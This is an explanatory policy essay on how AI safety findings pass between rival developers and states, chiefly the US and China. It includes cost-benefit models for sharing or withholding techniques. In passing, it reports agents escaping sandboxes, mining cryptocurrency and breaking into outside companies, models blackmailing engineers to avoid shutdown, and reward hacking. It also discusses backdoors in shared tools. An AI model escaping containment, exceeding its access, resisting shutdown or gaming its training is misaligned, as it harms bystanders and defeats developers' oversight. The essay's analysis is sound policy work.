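# How AI safety findings reach competing projects, and why secrecy and suspicion block their adoption by rival states

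## What a safety finding is and how it travels between AI projects

AI companies and governments build similar systems in parallel, and each sometimes learns something about how such systems go wrong. A *safety finding* is a result that helps make an AI system less likely to cause harm. It can be a warning, a method, a test or a working tool. A finding reduces danger only in the projects that use it. The developers of the most capable systems compete, and most of them work in the United States or China, two states that treat AI as a strategic contest. The spread of safety findings therefore depends on what rivals are willing to tell each other and whether they believe and adopt what they hear.

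One example is a run of accidents with AI agents, which are models that run code and use tools on their own. In December 2025 a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published *Let It Flow*, a technical paper on building a coding agent called ROME. The team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining and probing of the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, then matched the firewall's timestamps against its training logs and traced the traffic to the agent. Without being asked to, ROME had mined cryptocurrency on the training chips and opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address. It had got out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which developers run a system they do not yet trust.

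The following April, models at the American developer Anthropic began breaking into real organisations from test environments that the company believed had no internet access, and nobody noticed until July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, identifying three incidents by the next day, and urged other laboratories to do the same.

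ROME tunnelled out during training, while Anthropic's models used a connection that the company and a contractor had left open through a misunderstanding. No evidence shows whether anyone at Anthropic had read the Alibaba paper. But the paper was relevant, because an alarm on outgoing traffic caught ROME, and Anthropic later listed real-time monitoring among the things that would have exposed its own problem sooner. The paper had been public for months without prompting the search that a direct competitor's disclosure prompted within two days.

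### The forms a finding takes

The *sharer* is the project that has a finding, and the *recipient* is the project that might adopt it. The form of the finding greatly affects what the recipient has to understand and whom it has to trust.

| Form | What the recipient must understand | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Which of its own systems could have the same fault | That the sharer saw what it reports and is not trying to slow a competitor |
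| General idea | Why the method works, well enough to rebuild it | Very little, since it can try the method on its own models |
| Written procedure | How the rule applies to its own way of working | That the rule is worth its cost and, often, that competitors follow it too |
| Test | What a good or bad score means | That the test measures what its makers claim and leaks nothing about the model |
| Software | How to run it, and the code itself if it wants to check | The authors, for every part that its own staff have not read |
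| Trained model or dataset | How to run it or train on it | The process that produced it, which the files do not reveal |
| Hardware device | How to operate it | The manufacturer, almost entirely, if the device is sealed |

Adopting a safety finding requires the least trust when the finding is a general idea. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model which learns reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) picks up a range of other bad behaviour at the same point in training. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, lists the three remedies that worked. One is simply to tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the wider misbehaviour does not follow. Anthropic credits the name for this method, "inoculation prompting", to Tan and colleagues, who were studying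 it at the same time. In September 2026, *Shallow Beliefs* found again that inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Any laboratory that trains models can repeat the method from a one-paragraph description, without putting anything foreign on its machines.

A paragraph describing inoculation prompting leaves out the skill of choosing a prompt that works. Anthropic notes that it may be hard to pick an effective one in advance. This skill is an example of *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that nobody writes down and that passes between people who work together. A recipient who has only the paper has to acquire it by trial and error.

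A finding in usable form, such as software, a trained model, a dataset or a hardware device, is a *safety tool*. Tools save the recipient the work of rebuilding, but they also give the recipient two worries that ideas do not. A tool may contain a *backdoor*, a hidden feature that gives whoever planted it access or influence the user does not know about, or a *kill switch*, a hidden or remote means of disabling a system. The recipient of readable code can look for both. A trained model is harder to check, because it consists of billions of numbers (its weights) whose purpose nobody can tell by reading them. A sealed device is harder still, because the recipient can neither rebuild it nor look inside without breaking it. The classic safety device in this field is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without authorisation from using a nuclear weapon. In the early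 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union rather than the devices themselves.

Tests also require trust, even though they look harmless by comparison, because a weakness at one supplier can affect several competing safety programmes. The environments in which Anthropic's models misbehaved belonged to Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several AI developers. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May 2026. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular confirming that the same security issues had led to incidents with other laboratories' models.

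The form of a safety finding also matters to whoever shares it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four dangers in working with a rival on safety: the work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. A *capability externality* is a gain in what an AI system can do that comes as a side effect of safety work. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its performance and its safety. They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on written protocols and on *verification* (technical or inspection procedures that let one party check another's claim) than on shared infrastructure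 or on tests of what models can do.

### The routes

Publication spreads safety findings most widely, including between the United States and China, where it does so more than their politics would suggest. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. Open-source release also shares working code, as the UK's AI safety institute did with its testing software, *Inspect*.

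Staff who change employers take tacit knowledge with them. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of the research laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. His case involved general AI expertise, but safety expertise can move the same way. Industry bodies turn research into shared advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises members in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train a model's written reasoning to "look nice", because polished reasoning may no longer match what the model does.

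Joint testing lets two parties see the same result, as the American and British institutes have done. A contractor shared by several laboratories can also spread a finding among them, even if nobody planned it. Irregular, one such contractor, says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Government institutes and agencies can pass a lesson on to organisations that had no part in the original event. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, issued an advisory on limiting what an attacker can reach with stolen credentials.

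Laws can make a technique mandatory, as European Union lawmakers have done with machine-readable marks on AI-generated media. Diplomacy mostly produces joint statements, but it can also produce joint scientific reports. In May 2024, 30 countries, including the United States and China, collaborated on an interim scientific report on AI safety. The US and Chinese governments also held their first dedicated dialogue on AI that month.

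### Four steps at which transfer can fail

Whatever route a safety finding takes, it normally goes through four steps: one project discloses it, and another receives it, believes it and uses it. Each step normally depends on the one before, so the chance that a finding is used is the product of the chances of passing each step. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, about 24 per cent of findings would be used. But a leak or theft can replace disclosure, and a legal requirement can make a project use a finding it doesn't believe.

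*Disclosure* means that the sharer tells someone outside. Google's incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* already had the story. In some places, routine test results are disclosed even less often. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them. The companies may have run tests privately, but rivals cannot learn from unpublished results. Disclosure can also be partial. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript of its incidents and held back the rest to protect the organisations affected, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains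 that the company refused to give Congress information it had requested.

*Receipt* means that the finding reaches people who could act on it. The Alibaba team put its warning in a subsection on training data, deep in a long paper about building a coding agent. The paper appeared in December, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it to a general readership on 7 March. The incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry with the same date, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues point out that such databases rely on news articles, which probably explains the matching dates. A warning that no journalist reports may therefore never enter these databases.

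It is harder to say what makes a recipient *believe* a finding. The Alibaba team had the logs and still began with the wrong explanation, so an outsider with only a few paragraphs to go on has some reason to doubt the finding. Evidence from the recipient's own product helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. A competitor that doubts such a result can rerun the scenario on its own model.

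Politics can hinder the spread of safety findings between rival states. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by speaking of "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei was proposing a policy, not reporting a technical result, but a technical warning from Anthropic would reach the same readers.

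*Use* of a safety finding has a *safety cost* (often called the alignment tax), which is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up by using a safety technique. After its incidents, Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models and added several layers of protection where, by its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had largely relied on one. A developer in a close race may fully accept a warning and still put off the repair. Adoption can also lead to *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each step safer. For example, a laboratory with a better sandbox may decide to run a more dangerous agent in it.

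### Who the competitors are in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, dozens of companies build models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. Someone who wants a safety finding to reach the whole American frontier therefore has three companies to persuade, while China has no such short list. These are all companies. A *national programme*, meaning AI development that a state runs, funds or closely directs, can add official secrecy to commercial secrecy.

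American models lead Chinese ones, by a margin that depends on how it is measured. On 8 December the three American firms held all top ten places in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap had been 4 points in January, but part of the change comes from a revision of the index, which now gives more weight to complex agent tasks.

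*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days instead, using a scale meant for comparisons across years. On 3 December the leading Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag in days is the more useful figure for safety findings. If faults arrive along with capabilities, a Chinese developer could meet a fault in December that an American developer met in September, and a warning that took three months to arrive would be too late. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, the American developer has had longer to find the fault and longer to withhold it.

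The two industries also differ in what an outsider can inspect. Most leading American models are *closed*, meaning the company keeps the weights and outsiders can only send requests and study the replies. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict even that access in China. Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download them, run them without contacting the maker, probe their internals and retrain them. American researchers can therefore examine Chinese models more easily than Chinese researchers can examine American ones, although open weights do not normally come with the training data. Open weights also let users strip out safeguards. For this reason, Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of open-weight models as a limit on any safeguard that depends on the developer's control.

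Open-source models can also be useful in an emergency. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse the data from its break-in, leading American models declined because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Reuters).

The division is becoming less clear. Amazon has released an open-weight model, and *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek now delay releasing the weights of their strongest models. MiniMax found in testing that M4 could escape a sandbox and attack the company's infrastructure. The company is reserving some capabilities for a limited set of Chinese research institutions, so foreign researchers will not be able to examine them.

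### Four views

People tend towards one of four positions on sharing and adopting AI safety findings. Some would *share with rivals*, because an accident in a competitor's laboratory can hurt everyone. Others would *withhold*, because a technique that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it stronger. A third group thinks a state should *refuse foreign tools*, since it cannot know what a rival has put in them. And some doubt that generosity or suspicion matters very much, because they think developers *adopt only what benefits them*. These positions can overlap, since a government might give its own techniques away and refuse everyone else's.

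They disagree about the facts. Do better safety techniques make a rival less dangerous, or does the rival push ahead faster because it feels safer? Does secrecy keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, or does it mainly keep safety staff from learning about faults that others have already encountered? Can a recipient with enough time and skill find a backdoor in a tool, or be confident that there is none? When a developer ignores a finding, is the cause distrust, or only the cost? Is a good document enough, or do the specialists on both sides need to have known each other beforehand?

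## The case for giving safety techniques to a rival

People who want to share safety techniques with rivals argue mostly from self-interest. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can harm people and companies that had no part in building it, including those in other countries. A technique that makes such an accident less likely in a rival's project therefore also protects the developer who gives it away, even if the rival gives nothing back.

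The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. The damage was small, though, and the case for sharing depends on larger accidents that have not happened yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident behind this estimate was American, but a botnet can hijack computers anywhere, so an accident at a Chinese developer could also hurt American companies.

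A fault in a Chinese model can also reach Americans without the model escaping, because some American companies already run Chinese open-weight models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, says in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the United States could benefit if Chinese developers build American safety research into the models they release. The think tank wants both governments to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment (training a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the harm a model can do if that training fails). It adds that the United States might still want to make some safety practices public even if China published nothing.

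The Center for American Progress supports sharing safety techniques on the grounds that they are "not actually a long-term competitive advantage", and that a developer who hoards the best one makes it more likely that someone else builds an uncontrollable system. The first claim is open to doubt, at least for companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If customers prefer a model because it is safer, the technique behind it is worth money to the company that keeps it. The think tank would share only alignment and control techniques, and wants American companies to guard the rest of their technology against copying.

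### Who wants to share, and how much

The idea predates the current incidents. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which the US Congress had set up, recommended talks with Russia and China on how AI could make a military crisis more dangerous. It also wanted both countries to promise that only humans would decide to launch nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission who later became head of the research organisation RAND, has called for an AI version of the permissive action link, a lock used on nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same comparison and suggests that Americans could protect themselves by making a competitor safer, as with the Soviet Union.

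Senior Chinese and Western researchers, among them the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on limits for AI behaviour that each side could verify. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that American and Chinese experts already share a very general understanding of AI's harmful uses and of reasonable countermeasures, including alignment techniques.

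Most supporters of cooperation do not propose giving techniques away. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want an AI deal between the US and Chinese governments because unchecked escalation by either could undermine global security. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", a modest alternative to joint work.

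Amodei also supports cooperation, but he doesn't propose giving safety techniques away. In the last of his plan's three steps, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, and ABC News quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

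Amodei offers that prediction as a reason to keep the American lead. If it is true, it is also a reason to share safety techniques with China, since they could prevent many accidents there. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies are not careful about these risks either. Shultz would like more cooperation with China, but this objection weakens the case for sharing safety techniques. If Chinese developers already take the risks seriously, or if the American techniques work poorly, sharing them would prevent fewer accidents.

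Chinese officials and scholars who favour cooperation mostly ask for better communication. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Later that month the state-owned newspaper China Daily interviewed two researchers at Tsinghua University for *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao said the two countries share risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents. He proposed that the governments name the departments responsible, settle which incidents require notification, and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo suggested a channel for AI crises, with clear conditions for using it. These arrangements would work well for warnings, but sharing a working safety tool would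 need a separate agreement.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has also called for keeping AI "always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to want this, because a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. It also thinks the party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about China's own laboratories. The think tank infers this from the party's interest in staying in power, not from any official's statement. If the inference is right, the shared-harm argument also gives Beijing a reason to help make American AI safer.

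But opinion in China is divided. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, names two prominent opponents of restraint: Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister. The institute judged that those more concerned with safety seemed to be winning for now.

### When sharing pays

Sharing also has costs, so a sharer has to compare them with the harm it expects to avoid. If it cares only about its own losses, it should share a technique when

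a × Δp × L > k + s

Here *a* is the chance that the rival adopts the technique, *Δp* is how much adoption lowers the probability of an accident in the rival's project, and *L* is the sharer's loss if the accident happens. If it shares the technique, the sharer loses *k* because the rival's AI becomes more capable, and *s* because of any secrets it exposes. All three losses must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

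Suppose the technique lowers the probability of an accident by 1 percentage point, and *L* is 1,000, *k* is 6 and *s* is 2. If the rival is certain to adopt the technique, the expected benefit of sharing it is 1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This exceeds the drawbacks, *k* + *s* = 8, so sharing is worthwhile. If the chance of adoption is only one half, the expected benefit falls to 5, and the sharer does better to keep the technique to itself. The break-even chance of adoption is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

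Disclosure exposes the sharer to the same harm whether or not the rival adopts the technique, because the rival can study it for capabilities and secrets without ever using it for safety. The rival's distrust therefore weakens the sharer's reason to share. Suppose an American agency has a sound tool, but Chinese officials fear a backdoor and are as likely to reject it as to install it. On the numbers above, the agency should not offer the tool, even though both countries would be safer if China used it. The Chinese officials then never get to examine the tool, which might have reduced their distrust.

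The sharer has to guess *a*, and a guess that is too low can also prevent an offer. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible. An official who believes this will set *a* close to zero and see no point in sharing, regardless of what Chinese developers would actually do.

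The numbers in the example are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

| Version of the example | Benefit if adoption is certain | Cost | Chance of adoption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Loss of 500 | 5 | 8 | Sharing never pays |
| Loss of 10,000 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Written protocol that lowers accident risk by half a point and costs 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

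Much of the disagreement about sharing is about the size of *L*. People who expect a rival's accident to be a catastrophe should share a technique even if the rival will probably refuse it, while those who expect ordinary industrial accidents, with most of the damage staying in the rival's country, should usually keep it to themselves. Amodei's forecast gives a rough sense of scale. If a botnet did $100 billion of damage in the United States, a technique that lowered its probability by 1 percentage point would be worth $1 billion to Americans if the rival adopted it.

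The written protocol is the better offer when adoption is in doubt. At an even chance of adoption, it brings the sharer a benefit of 2.5 and a harm of 2, for a net gain of 0.5, while sharing the original technique leaves the sharer worse off by 3. RAND similarly suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and work on risk-management protocols or incident reporting. This does less to reduce accidents if the rival lacks a technical method, which no protocol can replace.

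*Δp* is the hardest term to estimate. It can be nonzero only if a developer's choices affect the danger. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster are not fixed, and that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing to hold it back. *Δp* must also be net of any risk compensation by the rival. Nobody has measured it for a technique that passed between rival states.

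### Reciprocity, signals and other missing terms

The inequality assumes that the sharer gets nothing back, but a rival may share findings of its own, as the Alibaba team did when it described ROME's escape. RAND points out that all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, and that the United States could learn from how those schemes had worked. In the original example, a return worth 3 would lower the break-even chance of adoption from 0.8 to 0.5. The sharer can count on a return only if the rival has agreed to it or has a record of reciprocating.

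Publishing a technique also has a limited advantage over handing it to one rival. The sharer exposes its secrets once, however many projects read the paper, so the loss *s* is spread across all of them. With three similar rivals, the break-even chance in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. With many more it approaches 0.6 but goes no lower, because each new reader may also gain capability that hurts the sharer. The advantage is relevant to China, which has dozens of AI developers.

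RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, but adds that a lead of even a few months could be important. If a Chinese laboratory would find a technique by itself in six months, both the advantage from withholding it and the extra safety from sharing it last only six months. The case for sharing is therefore strongest just before a dangerous period, such as the release of a much more capable agent.

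The inequality also leaves out harm to everyone except the sharer. An accident in China would probably hurt Chinese people most, and it could also hurt people in countries that build no advanced AI. A government that counts only its own citizens will exclude these losses, but a company or researcher who counts them should use a larger *L*, which makes sharing worthwhile at a lower chance of adoption.

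Finally, sharing can change what a rival believes about the sharer's intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that states which see American AI as a severe threat may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. Their proposal concerns restraint, but giving away a useful safety technique could serve the same purpose. It might be more convincing than a promise because the sharer gives something up. The possible benefit is large. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

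Sharing a safety technique works as a signal only if the rival reads it as the sharer intended, and Beijing may see an American laboratory's offer as an attempt to hold China back. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests an easier first step. The Center for American Progress quotes her advice to "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it", with the Hugging Face break-in as the most vivid evidence available. The think tank proposed that American officials open the September 2026 talks with a technical briefing on that incident and take questions from the Chinese side.

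Such a briefing would expose few secrets and would not require Chinese developers to install anything. Before the talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to disclose risks. The briefing would partly meet that condition.

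## The case for withholding safety techniques

Someone can accept that an accident in a rival's laboratory would hurt everyone and still want to keep a safety technique secret. In terms of the sharer's inequality, they expect large losses from a more capable rival (*k*) and from exposed secrets (*s*). They may also doubt that the technique would make an accident less likely, because a rival that feels safer may take more risks.

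The inequality already covers three of the four dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Capability gains, either everywhere or for the rival in particular, raise *k*, and exposing sensitive information raises *s*. The inequality omits the fourth danger, that cooperation may give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety technique that can be hard to share without also making a rival's models more capable. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that follow the instruction and get the facts right, and to reject abusive or dangerous ones. Because the training rewards both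 usefulness and good behaviour, a developer who teaches a rival the method cannot pass on only the good behaviour. The developer also cannot choose which values the rival's raters will reward. RAND notes that RLHF can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality.

Other safety work adds capability less directly. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks can be used to train a model to be better at them. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. RAND points out that efficient designs are most valuable to developers with little hardware, such as Chinese companies under American chip controls.

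When a safety technique also improves capability, giving it to a rival threatens a country's lead more than developing it jointly would. Both countries may gain from joint research, but if one gives away a technique it already uses, only the recipient becomes more capable. Bucknall and colleagues are particularly wary of sharing methods for drawing the best performance out of a model, which testers need to find out how dangerous the model could be. One such method, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some reasoning models.

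This argument against sharing is stronger for some techniques than for others. RLHF is public and Chinese developers already use it, so withholding it would achieve nothing. Bucknall and colleagues think that a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would probably not advance capabilities. They also see less danger in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model than in jointly evaluating the model itself. The firewall alarm that caught Alibaba's ROME agent similarly alerted the developers to what the agent was doing without making it better at its work.

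Even an alarm can help a competitor, though, by letting it sell its agents to banks or hospitals that would otherwise refuse them. A company that shares the alarm and competes for the same customers should include this benefit in *k*.

### The dispute over capability extraction

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of already taking capabilities from American models through *distillation*, which means sending many requests to a strong model and training another model on the replies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for wide-scale distillation early in the year. In April a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions over the practice, according to Just Security's *From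 Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House science office published a memo by its director, Michael Kratsios, accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns.

Three American security agencies went further on 8 September, in a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies alleged these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of interactions since late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core" of the companies' development strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

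China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the following day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI.

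The ministry's reply defends distillation, so the two governments disagree more about whether it is wrong and how much Chinese progress depends on it than about whether it happens. Chinese documents also show that it does. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

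Dependence on distillation is harder to establish. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, both to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation and to new American limits on the use of data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a forecast from Moonshot that concerns only the data-centre limits. The company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

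People who want to withhold safety techniques see the dispute as evidence that Chinese companies would quickly adopt any useful American method. The dispute also makes sharing politically risky, because an American official who approved a transfer would have to explain why the government was giving away know-how while threatening sanctions over its extraction.

Distillation draws on products that American companies sell, so keeping a safety technique secret does not stop it. In his memo, Kratsios warns that distillation lets foreign developers strip out a model's security protocols, ASIS International reports. If so, his warning also supports sharing, because American capabilities are already reaching China without the safeguards, and withholding those safeguards leaves Chinese models more dangerous than they need to be. This argument applies only to developers that lack good safeguards.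 A company that removes them on purpose is unlikely to install new ones on an American laboratory's recommendation.

### Secrets and hostile partners

Some safety research requires knowledge that a government would not share with a rival. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. Similarly, a good test of whether an AI system can help with biological or nuclear weapons contains expert knowledge of those weapons. Even an inspector who visits a data centre only to count its chips may learn how its owner protects the building.

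Negotiators have handled this problem before by limiting what an inspector can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory and photograph it, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft first, or supply its own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI, such as verification devices that don't need details of the chips they monitor. Rivals can also choose harmless subjects, such as a joint test of whether models produce false or biased answers, which would expose few national secrets.

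A hostile partner could also abuse the cooperation by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software or using shared computing power to develop a weapon. A backdoor in a verification system could let a country appear to comply with an agreement while breaking it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, although how well this works depends on how hard the backdoor is to find.

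Sabotage is a much greater danger in joint work than in one-way sharing. A laboratory that publishes a safety method doesn't give readers access to its computers, so they have nothing to sabotage. If it shares a finished tool, the recipient has more reason to worry about sabotage than the laboratory does.

Countries can use written standards to gain an advantage, even though standards involve no access to anyone's systems. Under World Trade Organisation rules, members are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones, which was meant to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have promoted standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, and that the rules are then used to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards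 bodies still work well.

### Which areas are safest to work on together

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety work against each danger.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
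| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is relatively low-risk because it does not aim to improve the system, and the parties can limit it to properties they all already know about. Protocols are the least risky because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can serve many purposes, and evaluations are riskier because they may involve weapons expertise or methods for getting the most out of a model.

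These ratings are the researchers' judgements about broad areas as a whole, so individual cases can differ. For example, Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software such as the UK's *Inspect* probably exposes no sensitive information, although it counts as infrastructure. They did not compare benefits, so a low rating does not show that an area is worth pursuing. A protocol that contains only what everyone knows gives a rival no new way to prevent an accident, although it may persuade the rival to use what it knows more consistently.

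No area in the table has a rating above moderate, which weakens the case for a general policy of withholding. The case is stronger for particular items, such as an unpublished training method or a test built on weapons secrets.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they are better protected, could also remove the benefit of sharing safety techniques. RAND compares these techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. American officials decided not to share permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to ready for launch. RAND fears that China might similarly put slightly safer but still unreliable AI systems into military use, where they could set off a crisis.

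Suppose a developer deploys a system once, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident. A new technique cuts the chance to 1 per cent per deployment, and the developer responds by deploying three times. The chance of at least one accident is now 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, so the technique has made an accident more likely.

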